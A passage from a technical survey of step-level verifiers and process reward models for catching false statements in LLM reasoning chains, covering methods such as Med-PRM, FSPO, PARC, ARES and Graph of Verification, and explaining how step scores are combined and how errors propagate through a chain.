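Med-PRM adds the missing knowledge to the scoring model's input. It uses the question and a reasoning chain as the query to search medical sources, including clinical guidelines and textbooks. It places the retrieved documents before the question and the chain, and an 8-billion-parameter model scores every step. Med-PRM searches once per chain, whereas the systems in the previous section search again for each claim or paragraph. This takes less computation, but the documents may lack a fact that matters to only one step.

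In one example, a pregnant patient has too much amniotic fluid. Step 5 of the chain gives a blocked urethra in the fetus as a possible cause, although this usually leads to too little fluid. A scorer trained by repeated completion still gave the step a fairly high score. Med-PRM, which had a document stating the correct effect, gave high scores up to step 4 and a much lower one at step 5.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, single chains from Llama-3.1-8B were right 68.8% of the time. A majority vote over 64 chains raised this to 74.9%, and weighting the vote with Med-PRM's scores raised it to 78.2%. Med-PRM's use of documents explains only part of the gain, because a version without them also beat the scorers trained on labels from repeated completion. That version was still trained on labels from a model that judged the steps directly.

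MedPRMBench tests error detection more directly. Med-PRM found 83.8% of the faulty steps, but the published scores imply that it also flagged roughly 60% of the sound steps in the same chains. The task supplied a question and a chain, so Med-PRM may have lacked the documents it was trained to use. Even so, its better answers on MedQA don't guarantee that a step with a low score is false.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues also trained a scorer, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that works without documents. It found 75.7% of the faulty steps and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the sound steps in the faulty chains. When prompted to label the steps, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the faulty ones (79.0%), but its macro-F1 was 75.4, compared with 86.6 for the trained scorer.

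The trained scorer's detection rate depended heavily on the type of error:

| Planted error | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Changed number | 97.5% |
| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| Replaced medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing earlier step | 53.4% |

It missed about a third of the replaced medical facts, even though its training data contained errors of the same kind. A changed number may conflict with the patient's details in the question, while a replaced fact may be hard to detect for a model that hasn't learned the correct one. Detection rates could be lower in practice, because models generated these planted errors and natural mistakes may follow other patterns. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues added planted errors to VersaPRM's training data and saw no significant improvement.

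### Stopping or redirecting a chain early

A step can be scored before the chain is finished. If the score falls below a threshold, the system can stop the model, delete the step and ask for another. The faulty chains in MedPRMBench average 9.6 steps, and the first error comes at step 3.2 on average, so a perfect scorer that stopped each chain at its first error would avoid generating about two thirds of the text. The trained scorer correctly identified the first error, with no earlier false alarm, in 89.0% of the faulty chains, and it flagged a step in only 2.0% of the error-free ones. Early stopping would therefore interrupt few error-free chains of this kind, although Zheng, Wang and colleagues scored finished chains and didn't test early stopping.

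Beam search uses the scores to choose between continuations. Suppose a model writes 16 versions of the first step. The system keeps the four with the highest scores, has the model write four second steps for each, and again keeps the best four. In the Texas question, a good scorer would give low scores to the versions that give the state 39.53 million people, and the system would drop them before the model compared the two states. A scorer that lacked the correct population could cause the system to drop the versions with the true figure instead, and beam search doesn't return to versions it has dropped.

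Zeng and colleagues tested beam search and a tree search that returns to earlier steps to try other continuations. Both beat majority voting across the 14 subjects, and both worked better with VersaPRM than with a mathematics scorer. They measured the accuracy of the final answers, so it's unclear how many false statements the searches removed.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to catch mistakes before they enter a reasoning chain. The system prompts Falcon-40B, the same model that writes the chains, to check whether each step is relevant and consistent with the earlier steps, rather than using a trained scorer. For mathematics, it also checks the calculations by extracting and running them. It favours steps to which the model assigns a high probability.

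The main comparison used the checks to pick one of 40 complete chains, so it measured selection, not early stopping. Accuracy on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 29.2% for a random chain to 45.9%. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it rose from 47.9% to 56.8%. The checks don't test whether a step is factually true, so a false statement that is relevant and consistent would pass them all.

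### Rewarding true steps in training

Step scores can also change how a model reasons. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several chains for a question and training makes it more likely to write chains like those that end in the right answer. This also makes it more likely to repeat any false statements in those chains. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), which NeurIPS published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, argues that such training makes models less factual. On HaluEval-QA, where a model picks the true answer from two, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8%, barely above chance.

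Their method, FSPO, compares each sentence of a chain with supplied evidence. A sentence gets +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence does neither. The checker is a separate model that compares text with evidence, not a process reward model. The reward for the chain is

reward = answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + average sentence score

Suppose the model writes two chains of four sentences each. (Li and Ng use eight chains per question.)

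- Chain A has the right answer, with two supported sentences, one contradicted and one neutral. Its reward is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25.
- Chain B has the wrong answer, with one supported sentence, one contradicted and two neutral. Its reward is 0.

The training method subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1 for chain A and −1 for chain B. Ordinary training would apply these values to every word, so the false sentence in chain A would become more likely. FSPO reverses the sign for that sentence. It also reverses the sign for the supported sentence in chain B, so training doesn't make a true statement less likely just because the answer was wrong.

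With this training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. It also rose from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The training data included 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions with evidence, so the step rewards don't account for all of these gains. Li and Ng therefore trained two other versions of the model on the same data. One was rewarded only for its answers, and the other was trained with the sentence scores in the reward but without the reversal of signs. FSPO scored higher than both versions on HaluEval-QA and on a harder mathematics test.

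Scoring neutral sentences as 0 avoids punishing true statements that the evidence doesn't mention. But false statements that the evidence doesn't mention also get 0, and training still makes them more likely if the chain does well overall. FSPO also needs evidence for each training question. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA supply it as Wikipedia passages, but most sets of questions don't include any. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) similarly criticizes FSPO and related methods as largely dependent on external knowledge to detect errors.

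## Turning verdicts on steps into a verdict on the chain

A step-level verifier scores every step, but a user deciding whether to accept an answer needs one verdict on the whole chain. Developers combine the scores in different ways. For example, FSPO averages them, while Zeng and colleagues rank chains by their lowest score. The choice matters because one false step in a long chain can sharply reduce the lowest score but barely change the average.

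### Four rules and one false step

Suppose a chain has n steps with scores r1 to rn. Four rules are common:

- All must pass: accept the chain if every score is at least 0.5.
- Product: r1 × r2 × … × rn
- Lowest score: min(r1, r2, …, rn)
- Mean: (r1 + r2 + … + rn) / n

Suppose one step in a 20-step chain gives a false population for Texas. A good scorer gives that step 0.10 and each of the others 0.98. The table compares this chain with a chain of 20 true steps that each score 0.98.

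| Rule | One false step | No false step |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Reject | Accept |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.98 |

If the scorer gave only ones and zeros, the mean for the first chain would be 0.95, and the product and the lowest score would be 0. The mean estimates the share of steps that are correct, which is useful to someone who wants to know how much of a chain needs fixing. It doesn't show whether the chain is sound, because the final answer may depend on the one false step in 20. Padding also raises the mean. If the model adds 15 trivial true statements to a five-step chain with one false step, the share of correct steps rises from 80% to 95%.

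The product is easier to interpret. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole chain is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores solutions this way. But long chains get low products even when every step is correct. For example, 60 true steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.30. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the paper that introduced PRM800K, reports a slight bias against longer solutions. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which deals with reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product. This removes the penalty for length, but a single false step again has little effect on the score, and the faulty chain in the table would get 0.87.

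Most comparisons of the rules come from mathematics. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that the lowest score was a much better guide to a solution's validity than either kind of mean. The differences are often smaller when the task is to pick the best of several chains. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference between the product, the lowest score and the mean. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean was slightly ahead, but the designers chose the lowest score because a single error invalidates a proof. Picking the best chain only requires a ranking, and the mean ranks the two chains in the table correctly. But a user who wanted to reject the faulty one would need a threshold between 0.94 and 0.98, and that range would shrink as the chains got longer.

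### Scores that predict the answer

Multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest makes sense only if each score measures whether its step is correct. A scorer trained by repeated completion instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. On a hard question, the steps of a chain with no errors might score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 as the answer gets closer, which gives a product of 0.13 and a lowest score of 0.4.

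*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore recommends using only the last score with such scorers. The last score worked better than the product or the lowest score for them, but worse than either for scorers trained on labels from people or from an LLM judge. Two older papers on mathematics, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), report results that fit this pattern.

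The last score is a poor choice for finding false facts. The medical chain with the invented AFP result ended in the right diagnosis, so its last score would probably be high. *PRISM* (2026) describes a verifier that judges the steps and the final answer separately, but the answer still affects the score more. The chain scores below 0.3 if the verifier considers the answer wrong and at least 0.5 if it considers the answer right. The steps only move the score within those ranges, so a chain with a false step still gets at least 0.5 if the verifier considers its answer right.

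Some work in mathematics rules this case out by definition. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines correct steps so that a chain reaches the right answer if and only if every step in it is correct. By that definition, the invented AFP result could not count as an incorrect step.

### How errors add up

The all-must-pass rule fits the question of soundness best, but it gives a verifier many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a verifier has a false alarm rate f and a detection rate d for single steps. Suppose also that its verdicts are independent, so a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Then:

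- chance of flagging a sound chain of n steps = 1 − (1 − f)^n
- chance of flagging a chain with one false step = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − f)^(n − 1)
- chance that false step k is the first one flagged = d(1 − f)^(k − 1)

A verifier with a false alarm rate of 5% per step flags about 16% of sound chains of three or four steps (3.4 on average), 64% of sound 20-step chains, and over 99% of sound 100-step thinking traces.

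If the detection rate is 80%, the verifier flags 92% of 20-step chains that contain one false step. This is higher than 80% because the verifier sometimes misses the false step but flags a correct one. If half of all chains are sound and the rest have one false step, only 59% of the flagged chains are faulty. If only one chain in ten is faulty, the share falls to 14%.

Locating the error is harder. If the tenth step is the false one, the verifier flags it first only 50% of the time. In 37% of cases it flags a sound step before reaching the error, in 5% it misses the error and flags a later step, and in 8% it flags nothing.

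Keeping false alarms below 10% requires a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step on sound 20-step chains and about 0.1% on sound 100-step chains. A developer can usually lower the rate by making the verifier flag fewer steps, but the verifier then misses more errors. The table shows an invented case in which the detection rate falls to 50%.

| Result for 20-step chains | f = 5%, d = 80% | f = 0.5%, d = 50% |
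|---|---|---|
| Flags a sound chain | 64% | 9.5% |
| Flags a chain with one false step | 92% | 55% |
| Flags the false step first, if it is the tenth | 50% | 48% |

The stricter setting misses half of all false steps, but it finds the tenth step almost as often as the looser setting because it rarely flags an earlier step by mistake.

### When verdicts are correlated

In practice, verdicts on the steps of a chain are seldom independent. Suppose that 10% of sound chains are about obscure subjects, and that a verifier flags half of the steps in those chains and none in the others. Its false alarm rate is still 5% per step, but it flags only about 10% of sound 20-step chains, compared with 64% if its verdicts were independent. With a 5% rate per step, the share of sound 20-step chains flagged could be anywhere from 5%, if every step is flagged in any chain with a false alarm, to 100%, if each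 chain has exactly one false alarm.

The formula that assumes independent verdicts can be far off, as it is for the medical scorer that Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained. The scorer wrongly flagged 4.8% of the sound steps in faulty chains. If its verdicts were independent, that rate would lead it to flag about 38% of error-free chains of the same length, but it flagged only 2.0%. Its false alarms were apparently concentrated in chains that did contain an error, perhaps on sound steps close to the error or on steps that inherited it.

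Correlation also makes repeated errors easier to miss. The invented AFP result appears in three steps of the medical chain. If a verifier caught the error in each step 80% of the time and its verdicts were independent, it would flag at least one of the three steps 99% of the time. But if it misses the first because it has no way to know the result is invented, it will probably miss the other two for the same reason, so the chance of flagging at least one stays close to 80%.

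Lee and colleagues prove a more general result about length. Multiplying step scores adds their logarithms, so errors in the scores add up on a log scale. If the step errors have some minimum average variance and are not too strongly correlated, the expected squared error of the combined score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For a model that scores the whole chain at once, they prove an upper limit on this error that doesn't depend on length. However, they assume a limit on the variance of that model's error, so the proof doesn't show that a judge can assess 100 steps as reliably as 10. In their experiments, step scorers did get worse on longer chains.

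### Learning to check every step

The discussion so far has assumed fixed error rates. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how a verifier can learn to make fewer mistakes, and how the two kinds of mistake trade off. The verifier reads the problem and the chain up to the newest step, then answers yes or no for that step. It accepts the chain if every answer is yes. Otherwise, it places the error at the first step that gets a no, as in the all-must-pass rule.

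One analysis of learning verifiers assumes that the problem and the earlier steps give enough context to check each step, provided those earlier steps are correct, and that the candidate verifiers include a perfect one, which always agrees with an expert. The learner sees one chain at a time, predicts where the first error is, and then learns the right location from the expert. A prediction too late in the chain is a "soundness mistake" (a missed error), and one too early is a "completeness mistake" (a false alarm).

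With 1,024 candidate verifiers, a learner can follow the majority of those that agree with all the corrections so far. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates drop out, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. A learner that must never miss an error has to flag a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each false alarm may then eliminate only one candidate, so in the worst case there are 1,023 false alarms. If the learner may miss one error, the paper's formula gives a total of at most 44 mistakes, and if it may miss two, at most 18.

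Such a verifier can also improve a weak model's chains. If a model has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step, it writes 20 correct steps in a row about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model retries the rejected ones, the model needs about two attempts per step, or 40 in total. If too many attempts fail, the system returns "I don't know".

Balcan and colleagues prove that the share of problems with a wrong chain is no higher than the share on which the verifier misses an error. False alarms mainly lead to extra attempts and "I don't know" answers. But a detection rate that seems high for single steps can still allow many wrong chains. If a verifier caught 80% of false steps and rejected 5% of correct ones, with independent verdicts, each newly accepted step would have a 17% chance of being false. Only about 2% of finished 20-step chains would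 then be entirely correct, compared with 81% if the verifier caught 99% of false steps.

Training requires many expert labels. The number of labels in the theorem grows slightly faster than the length of the chain, and it roughly doubles if the model's chance of writing a correct step halves. The learner also needs labels on chains that its own verdicts helped to produce, because a wrong rejection can lead the model to write steps that never appear in examples from a perfect verifier. Balcan and colleagues add that their algorithms may not be computationally efficient.

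The assumption that each step can be checked locally suits logic better than facts. For example, the false population figure for Texas can't be checked locally. Learning facts from corrections is also slow. For 1,000 unrelated facts, there are 2^1000 possible combinations of true and false, so the majority method may need 1,000 corrections, one per fact. The theorems don't show that a verifier with the necessary knowledge exists. They also cover only the first error, since the verifier may answer anything after a false step.

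### Whether learning needs step labels

Labelling every step takes more work than labelling each chain once. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) examine whether a model needs step labels to learn to reason well. They compare data with a reward for each step to data with only the total reward for each chain. When given only totals, the learner looks for step rewards that add up to them.

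For example, suppose three statements, A, B and C, appear in pairs, and each pair's total is the number of true statements in it. A and B total 1, A and C total 2, and B and C total 1. A and C must then be true and B false, although nobody labelled B.

Jia and colleagues prove that the learned rewards estimate the average total reward of a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps, with an error of at most a constant times

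H^1.5 × √(C × log(R/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of chains in the data, R is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how much more often the new policy reaches any one situation and choice than the policy that produced the data did. If the chains are twice as long, the same guarantee requires about eight times as many chains. This growth is polynomial, not exponential, so Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals is not fundamentally harder.

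The result depends on comparing single choices instead of whole chains. If a new policy is twice as likely to make each of the 20 choices in a chain, the whole chain can become about a million times as likely. But comparing single choices helps only if different chains pass through the same situations, and for a language model the situation is usually the entire text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a training method called DPO, that the two comparisons are then essentially the same.

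The theorem also assumes that the data already exists, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the total is the sum of the step rewards. Even then, it guarantees a good estimate of average totals, not a correct verdict on each step. If A and B always appeared together with a total of 1, the learner could predict the total perfectly without identifying which statement was false.

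A chain's label usually records only whether the answer is right, so it would not show that B was false if the error left the answer unchanged.

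## Tracing an error to the step where it began

A false statement early in a chain can affect every step after it. Later steps may reason correctly from it, and the mistake may become visible only several steps later or in the answer. Researchers call this error propagation. It makes errors harder to count and can lead a verifier to identify the wrong step as the source.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, give an example from ProcessBench. Mario needs snowshoes for his six sled dogs, each dog has four legs, and a pair of snowshoes costs $12. A model's chain runs, slightly shortened:

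1. Each dog has 4 legs.
2. Mario has 6 dogs, so there are 24 legs.
3. Each pair of snowshoes is for one leg, so Mario needs 24 pairs.
4. Each pair costs $12, so the total cost is 24 × $12.
5. 24 × 12 = 288, so Mario needs to spend $288.

A pair covers two legs, so Mario needs 12 pairs and should spend $144. Step 3 is the origin step, where the error first enters the chain. Steps 4 and 5 add no new mistakes, but both overstate the cost. A judge that read the whole chain in one pass accepted every step.

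### How to label a step that inherits an error

Researchers label steps 4 and 5 in at least four ways.

- Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, count a step as valid if it follows from its premises, even when a premise is false. Steps 4 and 5 are valid.
- You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, count a step as unsound if it relies on an unsound one. Steps 4 and 5 are errors.
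- Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give such steps a class of their own, "accumulation error".
- Fang and colleagues stop at the first error, as ProcessBench does, so steps 4 and 5 get no label.

Whether inherited errors count changes the score of the chain and of any verifier that checks it. For example, it affects how verifier A, which flags only step 3, compares with verifier B, which flags steps 3, 4 and 5 without marking which errors are inherited.

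| Inherited errors | Sound steps in the chain | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as sound | 4 of 5 | Finds 1 of 1, no false alarms | Finds 1 of 1, 2 false alarms |
| Count as errors | 2 of 5 | Finds 1 of 3, no false alarms | Finds 3 of 3, no false alarms |
| Have their own class | 2 of 5 | Labels 3 of 5 steps correctly | Labels 3 of 5 steps correctly |
| Have no label | 2 of 3 labelled | Names the right step | Names the right step |

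Verifier A's detection rate falls from 100% to 33% even though its verdicts don't change. Someone repairing the chain mainly needs to know the origin step, but anyone who copies the $288 figure from the chain needs to know that it is wrong, wherever the mistake began.

A step can also inherit an error and still be true. For example, a chain might overstate California's population and then correctly conclude that California has more people than Texas. A label for inherited errors therefore describes how well the chain supports a step, not whether the step is true.

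### Giving the verifier only the premises it needs

Ling and colleagues ran an early and influential test of step-level checking with GPT-3.5. They used four sets of mathematics problems, questions about dates, and a task that asks for the last letters of several words. For each of the six, they took 50 chains that human annotators had judged valid and 50 judged to contain a mistake. GPT-3.5 had to judge whether each chain was correct in one pass. It accepted 97% of the valid chains and caught 7% of the faulty ones, for an average accuracy of 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

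They suspected that irrelevant text was distracting the model. For example, checking the multiplication in step 5 of the snowshoe chain doesn't require the number of dogs. They had GPT-3.5 write its chains in a format they call Natural Program. The model numbers the facts in the question, then numbers each step and lists the facts and earlier steps that the step uses. The verifier sees one step with its listed premises and answers yes or no, and a chain passes only if every step does.

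| What GPT-3.5 read | Valid chains passed | Faulty items caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step, all premises | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step, needed premises | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| One step, needed premises, no example in the prompt | 75% | 31% | 53% |

Splitting the chain while still supplying all the premises raised the average by 5 points. Removing the premises that a step didn't need raised it by another 12, so most of the gain came from the shorter context. But when the prompt didn't include a worked example of a check, the average was barely better than for whole chains.

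The first row is not fully comparable with the others because the whole-chain judge read ordinary chains, while the step-level judge read chains in the new format. The test items also differed, since the whole-chain test used complete faulty chains and the step-level tests used single faulty steps. The step-level rows share a format and type of test item, so the 12-point difference between them is better supported than the 5-point one.

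The results behind these averages also varied widely between tasks. On grade-school mathematics, checking each step with only the premises it needs passed 84% of the valid chains and caught 84% of the faulty steps. On the last-letters task, it caught only 6% of the faulty steps. Ling and colleagues suggest that this is because every step in that task depends on all the earlier ones, so almost no premises can be left out.

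None of these tasks requires specialist facts, but the verifier can use common knowledge. For example, it should reject "November has 29 days" even if the question doesn't give the length of the month. The verifier did not catch misreadings of the question. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the chain uses valid arithmetic to convert the quarters into 250 "pennies", as if the question were about value instead of coins.

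GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the 7% is not evidence about current models. Later work has kept the idea of premises and tested it on stronger models.

### Finding the premises after the chain is written

Most chains don't list their premises. Mukherjee and colleagues have a language model find them afterwards, in a method called PARC:

1. For each step, the model reads the question and the chain so far, and names the earlier steps that the step directly needs.
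2. The model checks the step's mathematics without any context, then checks whether the step is consistent with its premises.
3. A program follows the links and marks a step as an accumulation error if it passed both checks but relies on a faulty step.

In the snowshoe chain, a verifier that interprets "pair" correctly would reject step 3. The program would then mark step 4 because it relies on step 3, and step 5 because it relies on step 4.

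The table gives accuracy by step type for chains that reached wrong answers to grade-school problems. In the "chain so far" rows, the model read all the earlier steps and chose a label directly.

| Model and input | Sound steps | Steps with their own error | Steps that inherit an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, chain so far | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
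| GPT-4o, chain so far | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

The last column shows the largest gain, but much of it probably comes from the program, which works out which steps inherit an error once the model has found the original error and the links between steps. The gains on steps with their own error, 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, are better evidence that a shorter context helps a model notice mistakes.

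The shorter context also produced more false alarms. On chains that reached the right answer to harder mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%, and GPT-4o's fell from 99% to 92%. The drops were even larger for smaller models.

Natural errors were harder to find than planted ones. When GPT-4o was given the chain up to each step, it labelled 75% of steps correctly in grade-school chains with planted errors, and 54% in chains that had gone wrong naturally. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. Mukherjee and colleagues inspected 71 samples and found problems with the error labels in 5 and with the premises in 4.

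### Carrying doubt forward as a probability

PARC treats each premise as either sound or faulty, although a verifier is often unsure. The method that You and colleagues propose, ARES, passes this uncertainty on to later steps:

1. Start with the facts in the question, called base claims.
2. Ask a model how likely it is that the claims kept so far entail the next step, and record that probability.
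3. Keep the step as a premise with that probability, and otherwise drop it.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, repeat the whole run many times, and average the recorded probabilities for each step.

Suppose the model gives step 3 of the snowshoe chain a probability of 0.2. In about one run out of five, ARES keeps step 3, and step 4 then follows from it with a probability of 1. In the other runs, the premises don't give the number of pairs, so step 4 gets 0. Steps 4 and 5 therefore both average 0.2. A verifier that always supplied every earlier step would give steps 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 1 and 1.

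Steps that look sound but rely on an earlier error also score low, so the last step's score can be used to judge the whole chain. You et al. tested this on pairs of solutions, one original and one with an error added. Using only the last score, ARES picked the original 66% of the time, compared with 24% for a simpler verifier that always judged each step with all earlier steps as context. When the scores for all steps were averaged instead, the simpler verifier did better, at 79% against 73% for ARES.

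ARES comes with a guarantee about the number of runs. With at least

N = ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

runs, the averages for all m steps are within ε of their exact values, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 10 steps, 265 runs give a 90% chance that every average is within 0.1. The exact value is what the method would return after endless runs with the same model. If that model is confidently wrong about a step, more runs won't correct it.

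The guarantee also doesn't cover facts about the world. The ARES paper assumes that the base claims are true and leaves checking them to other methods. A fact that the model recalls halfway through a chain, such as a director's date of birth, usually doesn't follow from the question. A strict entailment check would give it a low score even if it were true, and ARES would pass the low score on to the steps that use it.

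The next table gives macro-F1 with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The LLM judge reads the whole chain and labels each step.

| Chains | ARES | Each step with all earlier claims | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees (invented logic rules) | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| PRMBench | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DeltaBench | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

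ARES leads clearly on the first two sets, which You and colleagues built so that errors would propagate. On the other two, it barely beats one of the simpler methods or ties with it. They explain that errors propagate less in naturally written chains, and that annotators don't always label inherited errors.

Part of the lead on ClaimTrees probably comes from the labelling convention. In one example, a step uses a rule that doesn't exist, and the next step correctly applies a real rule to the result. The LLM judge rejected the first step and passed the second. Passing the second step counts as a missed error here, but Ling and colleagues would count it as correct.

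The method also depends heavily on the underlying model. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, ARES scored only 0.50 on DeltaBench.

### Supplying everything that has passed so far

Fang and colleagues argue that picking out minimal premises is fragile in ordinary prose, where a sentence may implicitly rely on several others. Their Graph of Verification lets the user choose the size of each unit to check and how much context to provide with it. In formal work, the verifier can check a single equation given its direct premises, while in prose it can check a paragraph given all the earlier ones. It checks premises before the steps that use them and stops at the first unit it rejects.

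They tested the small units on a number puzzle. The solver starts with a row of numbers, adds each pair of neighbours to form the next row, and repeats this until one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. Half of the test chains had one wrong digit. When Qwen2.5-72B read the whole solution, its score fell from 99.6 with two starting numbers to 49.5 with eight. When it checked one addition at a time, it still scored 98.1 with eight. Each addition contains everything needed to check it, which is seldom true of a claim about the world.

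For ProcessBench, they used paragraphs and supplied all the earlier ones. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Method | Grade-school problems | Competition problems | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 59.8 | 49.4 | 35.9 |
| PARC | 70.0 | 66.5 | no result |
| Graph of Verification | 78.1 | 72.7 | 65.2 |

Fang and colleagues took the PARC scores from its authors' reply to reviewers because the code was not yet available. The gain over whole-chain checking also varied by model. Llama-3.3-70B scored 78.6 on the grade-school problems with either method. On the olympiad problems, checking paragraph by paragraph raised its rate of identifying the first error from 31% to 57%, but lowered the share of sound solutions it accepted from 90% to 65%. Checking by units cost about 3 to 10 times as much as checking the whole chain.

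Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*NCV*, 2025) tried to reduce that computation. Their method splits each step into single assertions and prompts a model for a one-word verdict on each, given the problem and the assertions accepted so far. It repeats the prompt three times for each assertion, takes the majority verdict, and stops at the first rejection. The scores below are averages over four sets of ProcessBench problems, again with Qwen2.5-32B.

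| Method | Score | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain, one pass | 45.2 | 177 |
| Whole chain, vote of eight | 49.3 | 1,619 |
| Single assertions, asked once | 54.9 | not given |
| Single assertions, asked three times | 61.4 | 28 |
| Single assertions, with written reasoning | 69.0 | not given |

The token counts seem to cover only the text that the model wrote, not the earlier assertions that it reads again for each check, so the real saving is probably smaller. The main results of the NCV paper list a score of 69.0 for the one-word version, but its comparison of variants lists that score for the version with written reasoning, and the low token count goes with the score of 61.4.

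These results complicate the lesson from GPT-3.5. Both methods give the verifier all the earlier text it has accepted, yet both beat whole-chain checking by a wide margin. Newer models may be less easily distracted by irrelevant text. Stopping at the first error may also help, since the verifier doesn't have to judge later steps that rely on a rejected one. Neither team varied only the number of premises while keeping the units and the prompt the same, which would settle the question.

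A verifier that stops at the first error can miss that error and then treat it as correct when checking later steps. The ProcessBench prompt for Graph of Verification, for example, labels the earlier paragraphs "Correct Preceding Steps". If the verifier accepted the false claim about pairs of snowshoes, it would check the last two steps with that claim labelled as correct, and would probably accept the whole chain.

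### Translating the chain into a program

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate the chain into a small formal language in which each step lists its premises. A program then rejects steps that rely on later claims and reruns the calculations. A language model judges what the program can't, such as whether a verbal conclusion follows from its listed premises. If a check fails, the model that wrote the chain receives the error report and tries again, up to five times.

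The translation can hide errors. If a robot's plan crosses a forbidden square, a translator that has read the plan might leave out the rule against crossing it, making the plan look consistent. One model therefore extracts the facts, assumptions and constraints from the question alone, before another translates the chain. On a subset of robot planning tasks, this two-stage method had a success rate of 94.7%, compared with 88.4% for one-stage translation. On questions about family relationships in short stories, it did slightly worse (69.3% against 70.7%).

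Rerunning calculations does little to catch false facts. The snowshoe chain correctly calculates 24 × 12 as 288, so only the language model's part of the check could catch the mistake about pairs. With a Qwen reasoning model, the system raised success on robot planning from 60% to 89%, while an older self-checking method reached 70%. The system had no such advantage on family relationships, where there is little to calculate and both methods scored about 70%. In a mathematics competition, it solved 2 more problems out of 30 than the unaided model. These figures are for answers after repair, so they don't show how often the system detects faulty steps.

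### Where an error appears and where it began

The methods so far treat the first step that fails a check as the source of the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that this step may only be where an earlier error becomes visible.

Suppose, in a variation on the Einstein example, a question gives his year of birth, 1879, and asks how old he was when he died. The chain has two steps: "He died in 1965" and "So he was 76 when he died." He actually died in 1955, at 76, so only the first step is false. A verifier that doesn't know the year he died would accept that step and then reject the second, because someone born in 1879 would have been at least 85 in 1965.

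The method that Wang and colleagues propose, PRO, looks in both directions:

1. The incoming check asks whether a step follows from the question and the accepted earlier steps.
2. The outgoing check asks whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. In the Einstein chain, the first step passes the incoming check and fails this one.
3. When the two checks disagree, PRO splits the step and its successor into smaller pieces and checks them again. The earliest step that still fails marks where the error appears.
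4. A model reads the full chain and proposes possible origins. PRO keeps up to five, including the step from stage 3.
5. PRO rewrites each candidate and repeats the checks to see whether the conflict disappears. The model then uses all this evidence to pick the origin.

In the Einstein chain, changing either 1965 to 1955 or 76 to 86 would remove the conflict. The checks can show that the two steps conflict, but finding the false one requires knowing when Einstein died. PRO has no search stage, so this knowledge has to come from the model.

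Wang and colleagues tested PRO on 450 medical chains, which rely on facts more than the mathematics sets do. The errors in the faulty chains were planted. "Accepted" is the share of sound chains that the verifier accepted, and "located" is the share of faulty chains in which it identified the first error.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B: accepted | Qwen2.5-32B: located | DeepSeek-V3.2: accepted | DeepSeek-V3.2: located |
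|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 99% | 18% | 33% | 45% |
| PARC | 88% | 25% | 68% | 24% |
| Graph of Verification | 82% | 28% | 59% | 34% |
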